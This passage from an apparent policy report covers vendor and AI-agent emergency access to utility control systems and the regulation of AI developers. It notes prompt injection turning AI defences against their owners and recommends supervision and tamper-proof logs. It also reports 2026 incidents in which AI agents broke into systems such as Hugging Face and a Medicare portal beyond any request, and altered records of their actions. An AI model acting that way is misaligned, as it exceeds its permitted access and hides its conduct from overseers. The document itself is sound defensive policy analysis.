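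An AI agent needs a comparable check. In their May 2026 guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend that an agent give fresh cryptographic proof of its identity before every privileged request. They also recommend that it prove it is running the expected, unmodified code. The signatories of the August letter also asked that developers keep agents' identities traceable.

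Call-backs don't work if the phones are down. In CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, Andrew Faulhaber expects a large attack across several sectors to degrade digital communications. He recommends a physical operations centre where government bodies can work together in person, and exercises that include companies before a crisis. A small utility could similarly agree with its state's emergency office on a place for its staff to meet a vendor's engineer.

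### An attacker who provokes the emergency

An attacker who has stolen a vendor engineer's login cannot use it while the utility keeps the connection closed. But the attacker could lock a single controller, as happened in many towns in July, and wait for the utility to ask for help. Calling the engineer back to confirm their identity would not prevent this, because the real engineer would answer. The utility would then switch on the engineer's account, and the attacker would log in with the stolen password.

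The utility can prevent this by never reusing an account. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend issuing credentials only when someone needs them and having them expire when the job is done. A login stolen in May would then not work in July. The utility should also create the credentials itself, since an intruder at the vendor might otherwise see them first.

Requiring a named employee to approve emergency access limits what an attacker gains if other safeguards fail. Before opening a session, that employee checks with someone at the site what has broken. If one controller is locked, the session should cover only that controller, not the whole control network. The session should also end automatically, perhaps after four hours, and need new approval to continue. Otherwise, a manager might go home and leave it open for days.

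CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries published on 3 December 2025, is official guidance on using AI with plant equipment. The agencies want any new remote connection for an AI system to go through the operator's existing jump host, a guarded computer that every outside user has to pass through, so staff can watch and cut off all sessions in one place. The FBI gave water utilities the same advice in July.

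Emergency connections can stay in place after the emergency ends. CISA warned in July that attackers were reaching water systems through cellular modems that staff, vendors or contractors had installed, some of which might not appear in any records. An attacker could later use a modem that a vendor installed during an emergency, so the utility needs to record it the same day and remove it afterwards.

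### An attacker who is already inside the vendor

An attacker working from the vendor's own systems can pass every identity check. Micro-Comm, which supplies control systems to water utilities, discovered a break-in on 31 July, days after the Minnesota attacks, and told customers in a newsletter on 8 August. SC Media reports that attackers released nearly 850,000 files. According to The Jerusalem Post, the company said that the breach was unrelated to the attacks on water systems and that the leaked files contained no passwords or data about its remote access to customers' devices.

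No public evidence contradicts Micro-Comm's account. But a utility that called the company for help in the first week of August could have unknowingly been dealing with a supplier that was investigating a break-in of its own. Utilities can reduce this risk by asking about current break-ins during the call-back and by requiring an honest answer in the contract. The answer may still be wrong, as Salesloft's first notice in 2025 was when it reassured some customers whose data was exposed.

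The more reliable protection is to limit what even a genuine vendor can do. Many controllers have a key switch with a "run" position that blocks changes to their programs, and the FBI and EPA recommend using it. While the switch is in that position, a vendor's engineer, or anyone who has taken over the engineer's account, can read the program but cannot replace it. Staff turn the key only to make an agreed change and turn it back straight afterwards. They need to check the program before locking it, or they may lock in an attacker's version.

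A supervised session adds a person who watches everything the vendor does and can end the session. Supervision is difficult because a plant worker may not understand an expert's commands, and an agent may issue them faster than anyone can read. If an agent needs 200 commands and a worker takes a minute to check each one, the session lasts over three hours. It makes more sense for the worker to review only the actions that could do damage. In the May guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors give system resets, deletion of critical records and data leaving the network as examples. They want the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to choose which actions need approval.

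The limits should be tighter in a plant. CISA and its co-authors wrote in December that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for OT. They also advise operators to stay able to turn off AI features and to limit AI's control of equipment when no person is involved. Under these limits, an agent could suggest closing a valve, but an employee would have to close it.

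Small utilities most need outside help but are least able to supervise it. Braham may have only one or two people available on the night of an attack, and they may be busy running the pumps by hand. Someone from a neighbouring utility or a state security team could watch the session instead. The contractor who built the control system would understand it best, but may not be the safest choice, because the FBI found similar network set-ups from outside firms at several victims. That similarity may have let attackers repeat their success across customers.

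Logs help after emergency access ends, provided the vendor cannot alter them. CISA and its co-authors recommend recording an AI system under its own identity, separate from people and ordinary machines, so that investigators can tell who did what. The agent guidance also recommends that a person review any request to delete logs before it is carried out.

The table sets out the controls for each way in, and how each could still fail.

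| How the attacker gets in | Main controls | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pretends to be the vendor | Call-back to an agreed number; fresh proof of identity from agents | The phones are down, or the contact list is out of date |
| Provokes an emergency | New credentials for each incident; approval by a named employee; access only to the broken equipment; automatic expiry | A manager under pressure approves too much |
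| Is already inside the vendor | Read-only access; a supervised session; key switch left on "run"; logs the vendor cannot edit | The supervisor misses a harmful step, or the attacker reads sensitive data |

A utility can find out whether these controls work together only by rehearsing them. It could call the vendor's emergency number one night without warning, issue a credential, open a session and cut it off halfway through. The next morning, someone should check that the credential no longer works. The exercise would show who can approve access at 3 a.m. and whether the vendor's contact still works there. The utility also has to join the developer's programme well before it needs help, since even Anthropic's two-day target for basic applications is too slow during an attack.

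### A rule for deciding

The utility can compare what the help is worth with what a hostile channel would cost. Let L be the loss it expects without help, r the share of that loss that help would prevent, q the chance that the channel is hostile, and D the extra damage if it is. Access pays when

r × L > q × D.

Dividing both sides by D gives the highest acceptable risk: access pays only if q is below rL/D.

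Suppose an attack would cost a utility $10 million without help. The other figures below are also illustrative, since nobody has published measurements of them.

- **Full control:** The vendor can read and change the control systems. Its help prevents 30% of the loss, or $3 million, but a hostile vendor could do $60 million of extra damage. Access pays only if q is below 3/60, or 5%.
- **Supervised read-only session:** The vendor can look but not change anything, so its help prevents 25% of the loss, or $2.5 million. A hostile vendor could do $6 million of damage, mostly by learning how to attack the plant later. Access pays if q is below about 42%.
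- **Exported copies:** Staff send the vendor copies of logs and controller programs, and the vendor phones back with its findings. This prevents 20% of the loss, or $2 million, and a hostile vendor could do $1 million of damage. Since $2 million exceeds $1 million, it pays whatever the value of q.

Even the best form of access may not be worth granting. The table shows the average net gain, rL − qD, at three levels of risk.

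| Form of help | Net gain if q = 1% | Net gain if q = 5% | Net gain if q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control | $2.40m | $0 | −$27m |
| Supervised read-only session | $2.44m | $2.20m | −$0.50m |
| Exported copies | $1.99m | $1.95m | $1.50m |

Full control is best only when q is below about 0.9%, because it prevents just $0.5 million more of the loss than a read-only session but puts another $54 million at risk. Read-only access is best from there to 10%, and exported copies above that.

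The low figure for D in the last option depends on what the utility sends. CISA and its co-authors warn that network diagrams, equipment inventories and logic diagrams stay valuable to attackers for a long time. If stolen copies led to a later attack costing $10 million, sending these documents would be worthwhile only if q were below 20%. The utility should therefore send only the suspect controller's program and the relevant logs, and agree with the vendor on when they will be deleted.

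Exported copies also limit the harm from prompt injection, which CSIS researchers warn can turn an AI defence against its owner. A model that works only on copies can still give bad advice, but it cannot act on the plant.

The rule also assumes that r is the average share of the loss that the help prevents, including cases where the channel is hostile. If r covers only honest help, the gain shrinks to (1 − q) × r × L, and access is worthwhile when q is below rL/(rL + D). The limits on q then fall to 4.8% for full control, 29% for read-only access and 67% for exported copies. The ranking barely changes, but exported copies are no longer worthwhile in every case.

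The value of r is probably the hardest to estimate. OpenAI's account of the water attacks does not compare the utilities it helped with those it didn't. When a controller is locked with a new password, r might be close to zero for an AI developer and high for Rockwell.

The utility has more influence over L, and the better prepared it is, the less it gains from granting anyone access. If practised manual procedures cut the expected loss from $10 million to $3 million, full control is worth granting only when q is below 1.5%, and read-only access only when q is below 12.5%.

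### Estimating the chance that the channel is hostile

An emergency is itself some evidence about q, because an attacker who controls the channel has a reason to cause one. Suppose that in any month there is a 0.1% chance that an attacker controls the vendor's emergency channel, and that such an attacker would always provoke an emergency. Suppose also that the utility has a 2% chance of an emergency for any other reason. When an emergency happens, the chance that the channel is hostile is

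0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 4.8%.

That is almost 50 times the original 0.1%, and full control would barely be worth granting. If call-backs and new credentials stopped four out of five such attackers, q would fall to about 1%. Those two controls would help the utility more than a long debate about the vendor's general reputation.

The calculation also explains why the least intrusive option should come first. Staff can send copies within the first hour while someone else makes the call-back and checks the site. If the checks raise no concerns, the utility can open a read-only session. Manual operation gives the utility time for these steps, as it did in the Minnesota towns that kept water flowing by hand.

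### When the attack seems to come through the vendor

Evidence against the vendor can reverse the decision. Suppose the utility starts with q at 1%, then finds that the intruder got in with the vendor's own access token. If that finding is 100 times as likely when the vendor's channel is hostile as when it isn't, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to about 1 to 1, and q rises to about 50%. Giving the vendor full control would then lose $27 million on average, and even a read-only session would lose money. Instead of calling the vendor, the utility should cut it off before any other, using its plan for isolating a single vendor.

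Weaker evidence, such as a news report that someone has broken into the vendor, can also change the decision. Such a report might be only ten times as likely if the channel is hostile as if it is not, but that would raise q from 1% to about 9%. That is enough to rule out full control, and it would make read-only access and exported copies almost equally good. The utility should also lower its estimate of r, because a vendor dealing with its own intruder has less time for customers and may be relying on tools the intruder has altered.

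A stolen token does not prove that the vendor is compromised, because the attacker may have taken it from the utility's own computers. In that case, the vendor might still be able to help. The utility can ask the vendor's other customers whether they have seen anything similar, or ask the vendor whether the token was used from its own network. It should contact the vendor through the agreed phone number, not through the vendor's product.

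A second source of help matters most in this situation. The utility could arrange emergency contacts with both an AI developer and either an independent incident-response firm or its state's security team. The backup should not depend on the same developer's model, so the utility has to ask which model the backup uses.

A government has more reason than a single utility to worry about a shared vendor, including in a mass attack. Suppose 100 utilities each give the same vendor full control, with a 1% chance that the vendor's channel is hostile. Each utility gains $2.4 million on average, but if the channel is hostile, it is hostile for all of them and does $6 billion of extra damage. With supervised read-only sessions, the worst case is $600 million. A state that coordinates help for its towns therefore has good reason to insist on more limited access, even where a town would accept broader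 access.

Full control can still be right in rare cases. If the expected loss were $100 million and the other figures stayed the same, it would be the best option up to a q of about 9%. But the plants with the most to lose are usually also those where a hostile vendor could do the most damage, so D would tend to rise as well. Most utilities have a better alternative: the vendor's engineer or model reads the data and proposes each change, and a plant employee checks it and makes it by hand. This is slower, but it should recover much of the extra benefit of full control without letting anyone outside the plant change the equipment.

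## Who sets the rules, and who answers when a vendor fails?

Operators can mostly choose whether to close a vendor's account, replace its credentials or demand prompt warning of a breach, though a few laws require some of these steps. Newer laws put duties on AI developers, but they are about catastrophes and barely address a developer's connections to its customers.

### What operators must do about vendors

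The most specific rules cover the power grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, and the US energy regulator enforces them with fines that can exceed $1 million per violation per day. Under CIP-005, power companies must be able to see which vendors are connected to their more important control systems and disconnect them. Since 1 April 2026, CIP-003 has required similar controls at lower-impact sites, and owners of those sites must also be able to detect malicious traffic on a vendor's connection. An AI agent that logs in from its developer's servers would presumably count as vendor access.

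A third standard, CIP-013, covers purchasing. It requires a power company to have a plan for getting vendors to report incidents, disclose known flaws and give notice when one of their employees should lose access. But the standard binds only the power company, and it doesn't cover the final contract terms or whether the vendor follows them. A company could apparently comply even if its AI vendor refused every request.

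US water utilities have nothing comparable. Federal law requires water systems to assess their risks, including cyber risks, only if they serve more than 3,300 people, so a town the size of Braham is exempt. In 2023 the EPA tried to add cybersecurity to the states' routine inspections, but it withdrew the plan that October after several states and water associations sued.

The European Union's NIS2 directive covers medium-sized and large operators in sectors that include energy, health and drinking water. They have to manage the risks their direct suppliers create, warn a national authority within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and send a fuller report within 72 hours. Fines for the most important operators can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. NIS2 has no category for AI models, but it also applies to cloud and managed-security companies,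 so an AI developer that sells such a service might fall under it.

EU financial firms face stricter rules under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Their contracts for important technology services must include audit rights, and they need a plan for leaving each supplier. EU supervisors can also designate a supplier as critical and oversee it directly. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Google also develops frontier models and sells them through its cloud, so the list includes part of one frontier developer.

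In the UK, the Treasury can designate critical third parties to the financial sector, and the regulators' rules for them took effect in January 2025. A year later the Treasury had designated none, and a parliamentary committee was urging it to start, including with AI and cloud companies. No company is known to have been designated under either the UK or the EU regime because of its AI models. If a European bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, supervisors can question Amazon about the arrangement but have no direct authority over Anthropic.

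### What US states require of AI developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, according to Brookings. They must explain in the report why the incident qualifies and state whether it involved their internal use of a model, according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

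Operators will learn little from these reports. CalMatters (2025) explains that the public cannot get them through records requests, and that the state will share them with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed. The first public summary is due in 2027. Even if an AI vendor reported an incident, a utility using its product could hear nothing about it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Unlike an incident report, an audit could find weaknesses that the company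 has not noticed.

Congress could still override some of this. Pillsbury (2026), another law firm, noted a bipartisan discussion draft in June that would temporarily block certain state AI laws and create a federal framework.

### Would these laws have reached the 2026 incidents?

Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2024 before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, regards the narrower scope as a mistake.

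The gap comes from the definition of an incident. The online explainer *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* gives the threshold for a catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A critical safety incident is harm from such a risk or one of three other events. The first two are tampering with or theft of a model's parameters and loss of control of a model, which count only if someone is hurt. The third is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

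| 2026 incident | Why SB 53 probably did not require a report |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Nobody was hurt. The agents altered records of their actions, which might count as deception, but OpenAI was testing their hacking and could dispute the link to a catastrophe |
| Claude models in three test incidents | Nobody was hurt, and Anthropic did not report that the models deceived it |
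| Australian Medicare portal | Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI found no access to patient records |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | The website marked it as spam |
| Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic | Cathedral did not reach model parameters |

The threshold is also high for attacks on infrastructure. If an attacker went through one vendor and did $5 million of damage at each of 100 water utilities, the total would be $500 million, half the law's threshold. Unless residents were hurt, the vendor might not have to report the attack.

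New York modelled much of its final text on California's, so its law would probably have missed the same cases. A wider definition would have helped somewhat. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare break-in 30 days after discovering it, which is longer than either state allows. Anthropic's nine days for the police tip would have met only California's deadline. But both laws require developers to report to the state, not to the organisation the model entered, and neither deadline shortens the weeks before a developer notices an incident.

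OpenAI has proposed a change to SB 53 that would address that earlier delay. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the law to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face case but not the police tip, which involved no security bypass or compromised information, or an agent that damages a plant using a login the operator gave it.

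### The June 2026 executive order

The closest thing to a federal policy on AI developers and operators is the order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse for software flaws and a government preview of new models, both voluntary.

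The clearinghouse brings together AI companies, operators and the government to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and decide which fixes come first. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle, 12 days after the order's deadline, and said it was already receiving reports but gave no numbers. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon run it. In August CISA added software that checks reports and removes duplicates before they enter its existing disclosure system, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). That should help overloaded maintainers.

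In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that outside experts think the government has oversold the Gold Eagle clearinghouse but that it could help organisations decide what to patch first. Operators would still have to install the fixes it ranks, and their main need is quicker repairs. Michael Coe of the American Public Power Association told S&P Global (2026) that if the industry uses AI to find flaws, both industry and government must be ready to fix them in the same time frame.

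Gold Eagle is also another store of information about unfixed flaws. Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026) reports that the Treasury, Gold Eagle's lead agency, had a cyber incident at its financial-crimes bureau in November, while the White House was reorganising its cyber staff after a leadership shake-up. Companies that contribute also have legal worries. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* lists liability and confidentiality as unsettled. According to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), the main federal protections for sharing such information were due to expire on 30 September, 11 weeks after the clearinghouse opened.

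Gold Eagle deals with software flaws. The order does not cover a vendor's accounts on an operator's network or an agent that misuses them.

### The government's preview of new models

Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) nevertheless calls the order voluntary in form only, because it sets up a lasting system for reviewing models before release.

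The administration finished the rules for the preview by early August and met with companies to discuss them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. A month later it still had not published them, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A coalition from the left and right wants them released. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the discussions, so the companies that know the rules are mostly large ones.

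There is a case for some secrecy. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the real purpose is to give the government a head start on new offensive and defensive capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. That is a good reason to classify test results, but a much weaker reason to hide who may take part or how officials choose trusted partners, which a utility would need to know to apply.

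The U.S. government has little capacity to test AI. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

The administration has since turned to promises from the companies. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed a White House accord with Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The controls are meant to stop models from entering other systems in unintended ways, so the accord directly addresses the summer's incidents. According to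 NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), however, it has no penalties and does not specify who picks the auditors or what standards they use.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. If the auditors publish their findings, operators will have their first outside evidence on whether the controls work.

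### Who should choose which operators get the best tools?

At a panel in Washington the day after Trump signed the order, speakers broadly agreed that leaving AI companies to choose who gets their strongest cyber models was not good enough for a national security problem. Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026) quotes Vaibhav Garg of Comcast, the internet provider, as wanting "a public and transparent and well-coordinated process". He pointed to the 1990s as a comparison, when the industry developed shared customs for disclosing software flaws. Without such a process, he argued, important organisations might not get access. Comcast operates infrastructure and would benefit from wider access, but his point also applies to a rural hospital.

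The companies have reasonable arguments for continuing to decide whom to admit. They can see how people misuse their models, they can admit an applicant in days, and their reputations suffer if they admit an attacker. Government selection could also become political. The administration that would help choose trusted partners had excluded Anthropic from military work after a contract dispute. But a company has a commercial reason to favour large customers, and an operator it turns away has no independent body to appeal to.

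Much depends on how long defenders will have an advantage. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told the panel that China was three to six months behind. If so, a 30-day government preview would use up a sixth to a third of the lead before any utility gets the model, and a slow public process for choosing partners could use up the rest. Amy Robertson, an engineer at the defence contractor MITRE, made the opposite complaint, that 30 days might be enough to identify the worst problems but not to prepare defenders to deal with them.

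The order moves towards joint selection, but the selection rules are unpublished, so it does little to meet Garg's objection. The government and the developers would do better to publish the criteria together, let each developer decide individual applications quickly, and give rejected operators somewhere to appeal. Officials could set aside places for small utilities, which have little bargaining power.

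Wider access would still not be enough for many of them. Garg noted that an organisation has to run the model, confirm its findings, decide what to fix first and install the fixes, and many cannot do all of that. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told Congress that small operators in water, energy and healthcare were particularly exposed, because automation makes it worthwhile to attack targets that skilled hackers once ignored. He heads the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, and he urged policymakers to strengthen existing information-sharing bodies rather than create new ones. A small utility would probably benefit more from help through its state or an existing sector organisation than from its own place in a trusted access programme.

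### Should AI itself be critical infrastructure?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed on 20 August 2026 that the president designate AI as a seventeenth critical-infrastructure sector. Its report, *The Invisible Backbone*, defines the sector to include model developers, data centres, chip makers and the platforms that deliver AI services. The group argues that a flaw in one widely used model could spread to everything built on it.

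Designation would give the sector a place in national risk planning and a lead federal agency, which the group wants to be CISA. The government would identify the most important companies and share intelligence about threats to them. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* adds that designated sectors can get incident response, security software and threat warnings, often free. The proposal would also make AI companies report incidents to CISA within 72 hours under a 2022 law.

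Americans for Responsible Innovation tests its case for an AI sector against CISA's own criteria: a sector should be coherent, its failure should be debilitating, existing rules should leave a gap, and coordination should help. In 2024 the government declined to designate space systems and the bioeconomy as sectors because officials thought that space was already part of many sectors and that the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough. The group argues that AI has no comparable regulator and has risks of its own, such as poisoned training data and stolen model parameters.

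The first half of that answer is stronger than the second. No federal agency supervises frontier developers as a group, but AI is spread through other sectors at least as much as space is, which was the reason for rejecting space as a new sector. Matt Hayden, a former homeland-security official, told CyberScoop that frontier models would one day be covered, possibly through an existing sector such as information technology. He expects agencies to compete for control of any new sector, since the Commerce and Treasury departments have led much of the administration's AI policy. He also pointed to ANCHOR-CI, a programme that began in July. It allows CISA to call urgent meetings and CISA's director to add individual companies to existing sectors.

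Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk-management centre, expects the government eventually to designate companies like OpenAI and Anthropic as critical infrastructure. But he warned that the 16 existing sectors are "all over the place" in how well they work. The water sector has been designated for years, yet its smallest members still have no security staff. CISA would also have to take on a large new sector after losing many of its staff.

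From a utility's point of view, the proposal mainly protects the vendor. Better security at Anthropic or OpenAI would make an attack through either company less likely, and the reporting duty would be useful. But designation alone would not limit the vendor's access to the utility's network or require the vendor to warn its customers. The government could get the reporting benefit sooner by adding the few largest developers to the information-technology sector and deciding later whether to create a seventeenth sector.

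### Who can order a vendor disconnected?

An operator can usually disconnect its own vendor, and the NERC CIP standards require many power companies to keep that ability. Ordering every operator to disconnect the same vendor is much harder. In the SolarWinds case, the Department of Homeland Security could order federal agencies to disable the software, but it has no such power over a city's water department.

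Some emergency powers might reach further. If the president declares a grid security emergency, the energy secretary can order power companies to take protective measures. The EPA can act against an imminent threat to drinking water, including a deliberate attack, though using that power against a software connection would be new. Under DORA, national authorities can make banks suspend a critical supplier's service as a last resort. This applies only to designated suppliers, so it would not cover a bank's direct contract with OpenAI or Anthropic.

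These powers apply to the operators. If an attack spread through one AI vendor to 100 utilities, the quickest remedy would be for the vendor to close all its connections at once, but no US law clearly lets an official order that. The government would have to ask, and the vendor might hesitate because some of those utilities could be relying on its tools to fight the attack. A state could settle this in advance by specifying in its contracts who at the vendor takes the call and what the vendor will shut off.

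### Who pays for the damage?

The CrowdStrike outage is the best available test of who answers when a vendor fails. Delta Air Lines, which cancelled about 7,000 flights, sued CrowdStrike in Georgia over losses it put at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike argued that their contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. In May 2025 a judge let most of the case proceed, including claims of gross negligence and of computer trespass, the allegation that CrowdStrike changed Delta's computers without permission. If such claims succeed, an operator could sometimes recover more than its contract allows, though few towns could afford the lawsuit.

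Software contracts often limit the vendor's liability to what the customer paid in the past year. Under such a limit, a utility that pays $50,000 a year and suffers $10 million of damage would recover at most 0.5% of its loss. A utility using free credits might have paid nothing. If a utility bought its AI through a security firm, the firm and the developer could blame each other.

Legislation offers operators little help. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California's lawmakers gave up liability provisions to get SB 53 passed. The June order creates no rights enforceable in court. It tells prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but the main hacking statute depends on a person's intent, which is hard to show when an agent broke in without anyone asking it to.

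The EU's new product-liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and hold its maker liable for defects without proof of negligence. Only individuals can claim, for harm such as injury or damage to their own property. A resident poisoned because a water plant's dosing software was defective might win compensation from the software's maker, but the utility would have to rely on its contract to recover the cost of repairing the plant.

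A small utility cannot negotiate a better contract with OpenAI or Anthropic. A state buying for all its towns might, and it could ask for a liability cap based on the likely damage rather than the fees, with proof that the vendor is insured for that amount. Without such terms, most of the cost of an attack through a vendor would fall on the utility's insurer, if it has one, and its water customers.
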